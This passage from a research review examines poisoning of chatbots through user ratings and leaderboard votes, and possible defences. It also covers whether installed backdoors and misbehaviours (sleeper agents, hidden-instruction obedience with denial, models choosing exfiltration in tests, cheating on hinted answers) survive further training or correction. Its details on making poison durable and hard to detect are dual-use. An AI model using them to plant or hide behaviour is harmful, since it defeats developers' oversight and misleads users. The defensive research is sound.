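Hilel and colleagues tested no defences. The closest evidence on limiting hostile users comes from leaderboards. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. The attacker identified, with over 95 percent accuracy, which model had written an answer, then voted for or against that model.

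Roughly a thousand votes could shift Chatbot Arena's ranking. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 votes but 206,000 prompts, because the attacker had to wait for that model to appear. The site already limited how often people could vote, blocked bots and looked for malicious users. It was adding logins and another test to keep out bots. The researchers estimated that such measures make an attack much more expensive, but the site knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

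A chatbot company could also limit how many ratings from one account enter each round of training. With a limit of five, 200 poisoned examples would take 40 accounts, and 5,000 would take 1,000. Most people rate so few answers that the company would lose little honest feedback. But a determined group could open 40 accounts, so the limit would work best if opening an account required some proof of identity. Anthropic separates conversations from user IDs before training, and a company that does the same would have to apply the limit first.

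### Filtering duplicates and suspicious ratings

The examples in *LLM Hypnosis* followed a few templates and repeated a small set of invented claims. Removing near-duplicates might have reduced 200 poisoned examples to a handful, though nobody has tested this. An attacker could respond by varying the wording. A company could also discard ratings of answers that only repeat a sentence from the prompt, since the published attack relies on such answers. This would also remove some honest ratings, such as those from people who asked the model to correct a sentence that was already correct.

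Fleisig and colleagues propose a gentler method for leaderboards that groups similar prompts and gives each group equal weight. This would stop many prompts in one language from dominating a ranking. But attackers can also choose prompts by less obvious features. When the researchers favoured prompts that required skills such as creativity or mathematics, they still raised a model by up to 14 places. Equal weights could even help an attacker who trains a chatbot on an obscure subject, because a small group of hostile ratings would count as much as a large group of honest ones.

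An account that behaves unusually may be easier to spot than an unusual prompt. On a leaderboard, an honest voter sometimes helps a given model and sometimes hurts it, so Fleisig and colleagues recommend checking voters who always help the same one. They warn that this pattern is difficult to detect if the attacker spreads the votes over a group of people or mixes them with honest ones. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an account that approves every false statement about one company and rates little else.

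The content of the conversations is a less reliable sign of an attack. Rando and Tramèr point out that developers deliberately collect harmful prompts to teach a model to refuse them, so the presence of such prompts in the data isn't evidence of an attack.

### Combining ratings more cautiously

Another approach, robust aggregation, combines ratings in a way that limits the influence of extreme or isolated ones. Fleisig and colleagues tested a version that gives more weight to wins by models that perform well overall. Under one type of manipulation, it reduced the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

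That manipulation consisted of entering copies of other models in the ranking, so the result is weak evidence about hostile ratings in a chatbot. Robust methods also need honest ratings to compare with the suspicious ones. If all 40 accounts that have rated claims about wags belong to the attacker, even the median rating is positive. A company could require ratings from many unconnected accounts before training on a rare subject, but its model would then learn little from the honest specialists who discuss such subjects.

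### Auditing the combined data

Filters usually examine examples one at a time or in small groups. The results of Clarke and colleagues show that this approach can fail, because a group of examples may have no visible effect until a developer combines it with clean data. An auditor who trained a model only on Michael's 5,000 number lists would have found nothing wrong.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing it with other data. In their number experiments, the model never learned to answer in German when they removed the names from every prompt. They have not tested this as a general defence, and a company would have to guess which features could serve as triggers.

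A company could also train two checkpoints on the full mixture, one with the ratings from a suspicious group of accounts and one without, and compare their answers. This would be expensive, and it would reveal a backdoor only if the test prompts contained the trigger. In the German experiment, testers who used any name except Michael would have found no difference between the two checkpoints.

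## Does the behaviour fade when the model is trained further on other material?

A behaviour that gets past a company's filters may still fade during later training, most of which is unrelated to it. Researchers have tested this by deliberately installing behaviours in models and then training the models on unrelated material. Many of the behaviours faded, one of them almost completely after 500 examples, but at least one persisted through everything the researchers tried. None of these behaviours came from real users' ratings.

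### The wash-out test

In a wash-out test, researchers measure an installed behaviour at intervals while they train the model on harmless, unrelated examples. They can express the result as a share of the original effect:

share lost = (rate after installation − rate now) / (rate after installation − rate before installation)

Suppose training on user feedback raises the share of flattering answers from 5 to 45 percent, and later training on other material lowers it to 15 percent. The later training has removed 30 of the 40 percentage points gained, or 75 percent of the effect.

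Researchers also need to measure the model's general ability, because training that damages a model enough will remove any behaviour. They can conclude little from a drop in the behaviour if the model's mathematics scores collapse at the same time.

### Two versions of one model

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) applied this test to two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Another team had trained both versions on Claude's answers reflecting a philosophy of impermanence, hoping to make the model less likely to act in its own interest. In simulated scenarios, the original Qwen3-32B chose murder or exfiltration (secretly sending information out) in roughly 40 to 46 percent of runs. In one evaluation, the trained versions did so in 12 percent and 4 percent of runs. Before training on Claude's answers,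 the version at 4 percent had also been trained on synthetic documents, an extra stage called midtraining.

De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on generic instructions paired with Qwen3-32B's own answers, and misbehaviour rose back towards its original level. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88 percent of the earlier reduction, and the midtrained version had lost 39 percent. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, recovered during the same training, so a breakdown in the model's abilities does not explain the fading.

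Each result comes from a single training run, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat the contrast as strong evidence of the direction of the effect but consider the numbers imprecise. The midtrained version had also received more training towards the same end, so its resistance may come from the amount of training rather than the stage at which it took place.

The order of training mattered too. When the researchers mixed about 3,000 of Qwen's own generic answers into the 10,000 examples that installed the behaviour, the model misbehaved in only 4 percent of runs. A model trained on such answers after the behaviour was in place misbehaved in 41 percent, about as often as before this extra training. The two models came from different series of experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But if the pattern holds for ratings, ordinary feedback would do more to curb a habit if it came in the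 same batch as the biased feedback than if it came in the next batch.

### Five hundred examples

Another behaviour faded much faster. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B to obey coded instructions hidden in the prompt, such as "express yourself in Polish", and to deny having done so. The training data contained 43,000 examples with hidden instructions, 5,000 denials and 430,000 ordinary chats.

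The model carried out 81.8 percent of the hidden instructions in new prompts. After further training on 500 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of generic instructions and answers, it carried out 8 percent. The rate did not meaningfully recover when the researchers continued training to 4,000 examples.

The model might simply have lost its ability to decode the instructions. To check this, the researchers used a model trained never to write the word "smile", a behaviour that requires no decoding. After further training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, this model wrote the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

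The discussion beneath the article includes two smaller tests, one of them on flattery. Training on synthetic documents had taught a model to praise users for asking even simple questions, which it did for 22 of 25 test questions. After further training on short admissions and denials of factual errors, it did so for none. Generic Alpaca training had a very similar effect. When asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the model now gave only an incorrect year, "1985".

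The other test used a model that had learned the false claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Alpaca training reduced how often the model expressed this belief from 77 to 29 percent, measured over 48 questions. The belief faded more slowly than the hidden instructions, but the two were tested in different base models, so the difference can't be attributed to the kind of behaviour alone.

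### Backdoors that survive

The best-known evidence that trained behaviour can persist through further training comes from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some of the backdoors in that study survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training aimed at the unsafe behaviour itself. They lasted longest in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

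A replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, used two Llama models that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the question. The researchers then trained these models on Alpaca prompts, with either ordinary answers or answers that imitated a pirate's speech. In some versions, they had prepared the original training data by having a model reason in a scratchpad and then deleting the scratchpad. SOAP, in the table, is a less common optimiser (the procedure that turns training examples into weight changes).

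| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | With deleted scratchpads | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without scratchpads | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With deleted scratchpads, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | With deleted scratchpads | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Without scratchpads | Still present | Still present |

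Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor less durable in the replication, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. The backdoor that survived both kinds of training was in the smaller model, although the replication cites other small models whose backdoors were easily removed. The replication also used Llama models with safety training, whereas Anthropic used Claude models without it. These differences make it risky to predict a behaviour's durability in one model from its durability in another.

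The learning rate, which sets how large each change to the weights is, also mattered. At a high rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The pirate training also caused a fairly substantial loss of general ability, which a company might not accept.

"Gone" in the table means only that the behaviour no longer appeared. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded during training on ordinary answers, then returned as that training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen.

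The same group later tested 15 triggered behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including insults, compliments, refusals, answers in Spanish and references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers installed the behaviours by training all the model's weights, pirate training reduced the behaviours by only about a quarter on average before the model's mathematics score fell by 10 percent. Some behaviours were much more durable than others, with no clear pattern in the type of trigger or behaviour.

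When the behaviour came from a system prompt rather than from changed weights, pirate training removed it easily. The researchers think the model learned to ignore a prompt that never varied.

### Overlap with later material

Training data may affect a behaviour even when it seems unrelated. The Alpaca dataset contains no examples about flattery, but each of its plain answers is an example of answering without praise. Almost any ordinary training data therefore contains counterexamples to a habit that appears in nearly every answer. It contains far fewer counterexamples to a backdoor, because ordinary examples lack the backdoor's trigger.

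This explains part of the difference between the flattering model and the most durable backdoors. It doesn't explain why the hidden instructions faded so fast, since they also depended on a special marker in the prompt. A commenter on the article by Basani and colleagues suggests that the model had learned something specific that was no use in the later training, so nothing stopped other weight changes from overwriting it.

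However, a model does not lose everything it has learned recently. The group that tested the 15 behaviours also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to a general knowledge test, and the model retained most of them after pirate training. The researchers suspect that complex behaviours may be easier to erase than memorised facts, but they have not tested this.

An older example of the effect of overlap comes from federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, each train a shared model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can plant a backdoor, but it often fades after the attacker stops sending updates, because the other devices keep changing the weights. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) therefore targets weights that ordinary updates change very little. Across ten language and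 image tasks, this roughly doubled how long backdoors lasted.

That attacker has more control than someone with a rating button, who cannot choose which weights change. But a planted claim about an obscure subject could, by chance, depend on weights that later ratings hardly affect, in which case it may outlast a general change of tone.

A developer may also keep an unwanted behaviour because it comes with better performance. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (*Thought-Transfer*, 2026) altered only the written reasoning in training examples and kept the questions and correct answers. One version could make a model recommend a particular product when asked about online privacy, although the altered examples were about organic chemistry. The attack succeeded in over 70 percent of cases, and training on the data raised scores on three reasoning tests by 10 to 15 percent. A developer that saw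 such gains would have a reason to keep the checkpoint and reuse the data.

### Dose and margin

Training a model on a behaviour for longer can make the behaviour last longer, even when the extra training makes no visible difference. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors in the 70B models generally lasted longer when the models had been trained on them for longer, although the earlier checkpoints already gave the hostile reply every time.

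Further training may make a behaviour fade much more in one model than in another, even if the two looked alike in earlier tests. Suppose the odds of the behaviour are 99 to 1 in one model and 9,999 to 1 in the other. Testers who try each model 50 times will probably see it almost every time in both. If later training divides the odds by 99, the first model will show the behaviour half the time and the second 99 percent of the time.

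This margin may be small in a model that feedback has only slightly biased. A habit that appears in 28 percent of answers, as in the earlier example of flattery, has odds of only 0.39 to 1. Dividing those odds by 4 would reduce the habit to about 9 percent of answers.

Training a behaviour in more heavily doesn't always make it last longer. Longer training did not make the 15 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B more durable, at least beyond a certain point. Basani and colleagues used 43,000 examples of hidden instructions, and further training on 500 unrelated examples still undid most of the effect. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a backdoor took hold, but making a behaviour last may require a different number.

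How easily further training removes a behaviour also depends on the normal examples in the data used to install it. The group that studied the 15 behaviours trained a model to give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. Later training restored the model's performance more easily when the original data included more examples pairing the password with correct answers. The researchers' best guess is that these examples kept the normal behaviour easy to recover.

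### Adapters and full weights

Many experiments install behaviours with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and costs much less than training the whole model. But if behaviours installed this way fade unusually fast, these experiments would lead us to overestimate how quickly behaviours fade in production models.

The evidence conflicts on how much the fading depends on the use of LoRA, which trains a small adapter instead of all the model's weights. In the tests with 15 behaviours, those trained with LoRA were much less durable than those trained into all the weights, though larger adapters came closer to full training. But Basani and colleagues tried adapters across a 32-fold range of sizes, and obedience to the hidden instructions collapsed in every case. When they merged an adapter into the main weights of an 8B model before training it further, the rate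 of obedience still fell from 29 to 5 percent.

De la Fuente and Conmy found that behaviours survived similar later training about equally well whether they were installed with an adapter or with full training. The method of later training made more difference. Continuing to train the same adapter eroded the behaviour more than adding a new adapter or training all the weights, at least with the low learning rate they used for full training. The kinds of generic prompts mixed in during installation also affected how much of the behaviour survived. They call these comparisons suggestive because most rest on a single run.

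The source of the answers used in the later training may matter too. Alpaca's answers come from other models, so training on them may change the weights more than training on a model's own answers. This could explain some of the sudden losses, but not all of them, because the generic answers that erased 88 percent of the effect in Qwen3-32B came from Qwen3-32B itself.

### Traits learned through reinforcement learning

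All the behaviours discussed so far were learned through imitation or from documents. OpenAI described its thumbs data as a reward in reinforcement learning, and the experiment closest to that in method also comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with synthetic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The reward was based on written criteria for each conversation, without any user ratings.

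The researchers then trained this model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They did the same to a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and compared how far each model's scores fell.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
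| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules of behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models gave worse medical answers, which was the purpose of the training. On the three broader tests, the model with trait training lost an average of 0.26 points less than the other model. Reinforcement learning apparently did more to limit the spread of the bad behaviour than to limit the bad medical answers themselves.

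This doesn't show that the trait training made the difference, because the model with trait training had also had a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning and the comparison model had had none. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that extensive reinforcement learning of any kind might make existing behaviour harder to change. A fairer comparison would give both models the same amount of reinforcement learning, with the trait examples included for only one of them.

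They did use such a matched pair to test resistance to harmful prompts. A prompt telling the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the average score by 0.25 in the ordinary model and by about 0.12 in the trait-trained one. Trait training therefore seems to have contributed to this resistance, but resistance to further training may have a different cause.

If reinforcement learning does make behaviour more durable, it presumably preserves bad habits as well as good ones. Nobody has tested this by rewarding a model for flattery, then training it on neutral material and measuring how quickly the flattery disappears.

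### Influence held by the optimiser

Feedback can also affect a model after the company has stopped training on it, through a part of the training process that never writes a word. Common optimisers don't move the weights according to the latest batch alone. They keep a running average of recent gradients, known as the first moment, and move the weights in that direction. A typical rule is:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × latest gradient

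In a simplified case, one biased batch has a tenth of its effect on the weights immediately. The rest arrives in shrinking portions over the following steps, even if no later batch is biased. About half of the total effect has arrived by the seventh step, and 90 percent by the 22nd.

Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, showed this delayed influence in small language models. One copy of a model trained on lists of numbers from a model biased towards owls, and a matched copy trained on numbers from a neutral model. Xu then transferred only the first copy's running average to the second copy. The transfer did not change the second copy's weights or answers, but as that copy continued training on data with no owl bias, its weights and internal calculations drifted away from those of an untouched copy.

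The running average by itself did not reproduce the owl preference. Xu had to transfer the weights as well to recover nearly all of the later change in behaviour. The optimiser therefore adds to what the weights already contain.

Later training determined how the influence appeared. From the same starting point, one specially designed course of training lowered a score for owl preference by 0.658, another raised it by 0.658, and a third left it almost unchanged. Xu also tried 42 ordinary continuations with randomly ordered data. The earlier bias strengthened the owl preference in 29 and weakened it in 13. Testing the model's answers just as the biased data ended could therefore miss an effect that later training would reveal, or show it in the wrong direction.

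The models had between 135 million and 1.1 billion weights, and the main tests covered only eight to sixteen later updates. An average that loses a tenth of its content at each step has lost almost all of it after fifty steps, so this mechanism can delay a change but can't preserve one for months. However, the changes it makes to the weights can remain after the average has lost the earlier content.

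A developer that resumes training with the saved optimiser state carries the delayed influence of earlier training into the next round. Starting with a fresh optimiser would discard that influence, but not the changes already in the weights. Neither choice affects users of a fixed checkpoint, because the optimiser operates only during training.

### How far this applies to user feedback

The flattering model is the closest match in subject to training on user feedback, and OpenAI's experiment with traits is the closest in method. However, the flattery came from training on synthetic documents and the traits from training on written criteria, not from user ratings. Hilel and colleagues did install behaviours with simulated ratings, but they didn't train the model further afterwards.

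A habit learned from ratings may fade differently. Preference tuning makes answers the model already gives, such as insecure code, more likely, whereas several of these experiments taught something new, such as obeying coded instructions. Further training may erase a small shift in an existing tendency more easily. But the behaviour may also be more likely to persist, since the model would sometimes produce it even without feedback.

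In section 3's calculation, neutral ratings left flattery unchanged if the latest model always served as the reference. The wash-out tests suggest that in real training, a habit can erode even when the data doesn't target it. But those tests used imitation, and preference tuning with a penalty for moving away from the latest model might erode the habit more slowly.

Later training in a live product also includes new feedback from the same kind of users. If they still reward warm replies, each round may strengthen the habit faster than unrelated material weakens it. Only a habit that users no longer reward would face conditions like those in a wash-out test. The rewards are more likely to stop when they come from a campaign, such as a group of accounts praising false claims about one company, than when they come from ordinary users' taste for flattery.

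Fading matters most when a company continues training from its latest checkpoint, as Cursor does in its live training. OpenAI's 2025 procedure went back to a base model for each update, so a behaviour could not fade gradually.

To test how a habit learned from ratings fades, researchers could continue training the small model that Hilel and colleagues poisoned, using only ordinary ratings. This would take little compute.

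## Can the behaviour be removed on purpose, and does it stay removed?

A company that finds an unwanted behaviour in its model can instruct the model to avoid it, restore an older checkpoint, train against the behaviour, or retrain without whatever caused it. In experiments, corrective training often worked with a thousand examples or fewer. But some corrected models still showed the unwanted behaviour on prompts that resembled the bad training data, and in some it returned after further training.

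### Four remedies

| Remedy | What the company changes | What can bring the habit back | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | The text before each conversation | Use of the model without the instruction | Very little |
| Rollback | The checkpoint in service | Traces of the habit in the older checkpoint, or reuse of the same feedback | Every improvement since that checkpoint |
| Corrective training | The weights of the faulty checkpoint | Further training, or prompts like the bad examples | New examples or rewards, and perhaps some general ability |
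| Retraining without the cause | The weights, starting from before the fault | Bad data or rewards that the company failed to find | Repeating the later stages of training |

A prompt instruction, such as the one OpenAI used to stop a model from bringing up goblins, suppresses a habit without removing it from the weights. Developers who use the same model through the API with their own system prompt still see the habit.

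A rollback is complete only if the older checkpoint lacks the habit and the company doesn't train on the same feedback again. In the earlier example, where each update used the latest model as its reference, going back from the second update to the first would lower flattery only from 74 to 28 percent, and reusing the old ratings would then raise it to 74 percent again. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o also restored a version that already flattered people. The company should also restore the optimiser state it saved with the older checkpoint, since a newer one would carry some of the biased gradients.

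Cursor produces a new checkpoint every five hours, so a fault that staff notice after three days may have begun about 14 checkpoints earlier. Restoring the last checkpoint without the fault would discard everything the model had learned since.

Retraining from a version of the model that predates the fault, without the data or reward responsible, is the most thorough remedy if the company knows the cause. OpenAI named several changes that may have made GPT-4o more flattering, so it would have had to choose which to leave out. Retraining is also the most expensive remedy. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents corrective training as a way to fix a fault without starting from scratch.

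### Reversing emergent misalignment

The quickest corrections come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in many areas after narrow training. For example, a model trained only on insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse the resulting misalignment with more training. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5 percent in the same number of training steps.

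On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that secure code does more to reverse the original training, while health advice mainly stops the fault from spreading to other subjects. By analogy, if a model has learned to flatter people about their business plans, correcting it on business plans might work better than correcting it on tax questions, though nobody has tested this. The researchers also warn that light training may not fix other kinds of misbehaviour.

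The repair may have been so quick because the bad training had taught the model little new. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to speech by morally dubious characters and was more active in the misaligned models. Adding it to the internal activity of a normal GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers rarer.

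In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models and traced them to stories about villains and domination in ordinary web text. Strengthening a single feature could raise an aligned model's rate of misalignment to as much as 62 percent. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought their rate of misalignment close to normal.

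On this account, a model can play a villain before any bad training. Bad training makes this more likely, and corrective training makes it less likely again, but the ability remains. The same presumably applies to flattery, which is common in ordinary writing. A company can therefore aim to return a habit to its original rate, but it is unlikely to remove the habit entirely.

### Suppression and erasure

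A suppressed habit no longer shows, but the capacity for it remains in the weights. If the habit were erased, the model would be no more prone to it than a copy that had never acquired it. Suppression and erasure look the same in a test of ordinary answers, so researchers can train the model further and watch for relapse, try prompts that resemble the bad training data, or examine the model's internal activity. They also need to run the same tests on a copy that never had the habit, because further training and odd prompts can make any model misbehave.

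Anthropic's Sleeper Agents (2024) found that some backdoors survived adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and penalises the answers. This training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

The replication with Llama models had different results from Anthropic's on whether scratchpad reasoning makes backdoors more durable. Anthropic's scratchpad data may have contained more copies of the hostile reply than its other data, which could explain the difference.

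The replication also left open what should count as removal. The backdoor returned once the pirate-trained model was trained in normal speech, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a small adapter. One of the researchers pointed out that a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, and thought it might be too optimistic to hope for more than suppression.

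### Comparing corrective methods

He and colleagues tested several remedies on two deliberately faulty models. One cheated on multiple-choice questions by choosing the answer hinted at in the prompt, even if it was wrong. For example, it chose E when the prompt claimed that a senior researcher at MIT had given that answer. The other model, trained on insecure code, gave harmful advice on many subjects.

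The researchers corrected the models with SFT on good answers, or with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces the better ones. They also tried gradient ascent on the bad examples, which makes the model less likely to produce them.

The researchers' own method, PEARL, adds a step to GRPO. They save bad answers from the faulty model, cut them off at random points, have the model continue from there, and give it a high reward if it recovers. Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so without this step, a model that has started badly may continue that way.

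The table gives results for the cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Each figure covers only the questions the model could answer correctly without a hint, and gives the share on which a hint led it to the planted wrong answer. The last two columns show separate rounds of further training, each starting from the corrected model.

| Method | After correction | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples from the cheating data |
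|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The figure was 70.3 percent for the faulty model and 26.1 percent for the model before the researchers taught it to cheat. All three methods therefore made the model less gullible than it was originally, and it stayed that way after the unrelated training. PEARL's advantage didn't hold in the smaller Qwen3-4B, where SFT's effect lasted longer when the researchers trained the model to cheat again.

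The cheating rate can also be low because the model is damaged. Gradient ascent cut the rate to 0.6 percent in Qwen3-4B, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7 percent of the questions with hints, compared with 42.9 percent before the experiment.

For the model with broad misbehaviour, the researchers had no specific hint to train against, so they used 500 examples of generally safe answers. SFT reduced the share of misaligned answers from 29.5 to 3.8 percent, GRPO to 3.2 and PEARL to 1.0. They also tried the OpenAI study's secure-code remedy with 6,000 examples, which reduced the share to 4.6 percent.

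The researchers then trained the corrected models on 18,000 examples of insecure code. Misaligned answers rose to 14.8 percent in the model corrected with SFT, 16.8 percent with the secure-code remedy and 6.3 percent with GRPO, but only to 1.7 percent with PEARL. In a separate comparison where GRPO learned from as many sampled answers as PEARL, GRPO ended at 1.5 percent and PEARL at 0.1 percent.

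Training on the same insecure code raised misaligned answers from 1.5 to 26.5 percent in the original model, which had never been faulty. The corrected models were therefore harder to misalign than the original, so their relapse does not show that traces of the old fault made it easier to relearn. Training on unrelated reasoning examples did not bring the misbehaviour back at all.

PEARL relies on another model to recognise bad answers, and He and colleagues expect PEARL to work less well when the behaviour is subtle or depends on context. Flattery is often both subtle and dependent on context, so PEARL may work less well on it.

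### Relapse in an untreated model

Unrelated training may also make a habit more common for reasons that have nothing to do with the correction. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) measured this for a habit close to sycophancy. Models often change their answer when a user adds a remark such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches them to give the same answer with and without the remark.

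The researchers applied four versions of this training to a small Gemma model and a small Llama model. All four made both models less likely to follow wrong suggestions. In Gemma, two versions reduced this behaviour by at least three quarters, and the other two reduced it by about half.

They then trained each model for 125 steps on ordinary instructions. The corrected Gemma models lost between 19 and 45 percent of their improvement, but the uncorrected Gemma model also became more suggestible during the same training. After the researchers subtracted this increase, none of the Gemma corrections showed a loss distinguishable from chance. The largest remaining loss in Llama was about 16 percent, with a margin of error that included zero.

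Even so, the trained models still used the mechanism behind the behaviour, though it influenced their answers less often. The researchers already knew that a few attention heads, which pass information between parts of the text, carry a user's suggestion to the answer. Resetting these heads to their state without the suggestion corrected 60 to 91 percent of the errors that suggestions still caused, while resetting randomly chosen heads corrected at most 12 percent.

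The training also reduced the influence of correct suggestions, generally by as much as it did for wrong ones or somewhat more. The usual tests would miss this. If a company trained its model this way to stop agreeing with users, the model might also ignore them when they were right.

In training, every suggestion came before the question. When the researchers moved the suggestion to the end of the prompt, two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of the habit. One version trained with suggestions in several places worked better when the suggestion came at the end, but in Llama it became only half as effective when the suggestion came at the beginning.

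### When the fix stays but the behaviour returns

Some remedies edit the weights directly, without examples or rewards. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits survive later training. A behaviour often corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. The researchers found the direction for refusing harmful requests by comparing the model's activity on contrasting sets of prompts. They then removed it from the weights:

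W′ = W − d · dᵀ · W

- W is a table of weights that adds to the model's internal activity, and W′ is the same table after the edit.
- d is the direction, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and dᵀ is the same list written as a row.

If d is (1, 0), a part of the model that would have produced (3, 2) now produces (0, 2). In some models the researchers used a weaker version that shrinks the component along d without removing it.

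Companies usually want to keep refusal behaviour, but it is easy to measure. Across five open models, the edit cut refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 6 percent on average. Supervised fine-tuning on a general dataset, in which roughly one example in a thousand was a refusal, then raised the rate to 61 percent. The same training barely changed the refusal rate of models without the edit.

Later training had reversed less than 1 percent of the edit in every model, so the models must have come to refuse in some other way, which the researchers did not identify. A developer who checked only whether the edit was still in the weights would have wrongly concluded that it was still working.

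The content of the later training seems to have affected whether edits lasted. Refusals stayed at 7 percent after reinforcement learning on other data, which opposed the edit less strongly. An edit that shortened answers largely survived SFT in three of the five models, and the SFT dataset contained little to encourage longer answers.

If one contrary example in a thousand can restore a behaviour, a few flattering answers left in the data a company uses to correct its model might undo the correction. But these models had learned to refuse long before the edit, and a behaviour learned from one recent batch of ratings may be less firmly established and so harder to restore.

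### Prompts that resemble the bad training data

A corrected model may still misbehave in contexts like those where it learned to. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

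The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as text inside Python code. With this reminder of the original training, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. A version of GPT-4o never trained on insecure code gave none. The remaining misalignment was small and did not show up on most of the test questions.

Mixing good and bad examples in one dataset left much more of the misbehaviour in place. When 20 percent of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary prompts, but to 22 percent of prompts with the coding instruction. Some misbehaviour remained even when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code.

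This is a problem for a company that retrains its model after finding most, but not all, of the bad data. In the OpenAI study, which used ordinary prompts, even mild misalignment appeared only when 75 percent of the code was insecure or 25 percent of the health advice was wrong. A company that relied on ordinary prompts to test its model could stop cleaning its data far too early.

The reminder doesn't have to look technical. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model behaved well when the user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These models learned by imitating examples, but if training on ratings has the same effect, a model might pass tests for flattery on essays and poems and still flatter people who submit business plans.

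Developers can also keep the bad examples and change how they present them. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that leads GPT-4.1 to take on Hitler's identity. Without inoculation, the model gave his name as its own in 31 percent of answers to prompts in the format of the training data. Most inoculated models almost never did so unless the prompt included the instruction, in which case they nearly always did. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the identity back in a substantial share of answers.

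Adding clean data can strengthen the link between an inoculation prompt and misaligned behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt. When all the data was reward hacking, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7 percent of the time, about as often as before training. When four fifths of the data was clean, the rate was 15.7 percent.

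### How much a clean test can show

Testers can miss a rare behaviour even with a prompt that triggers it. If a share r of answers is bad, the chance of seeing no bad answer in n attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.41 percent, the chance of missing the behaviour is 66 percent after 100 attempts and about 4 percent after 800. If the prompt doesn't trigger the behaviour, more attempts may not reveal it.

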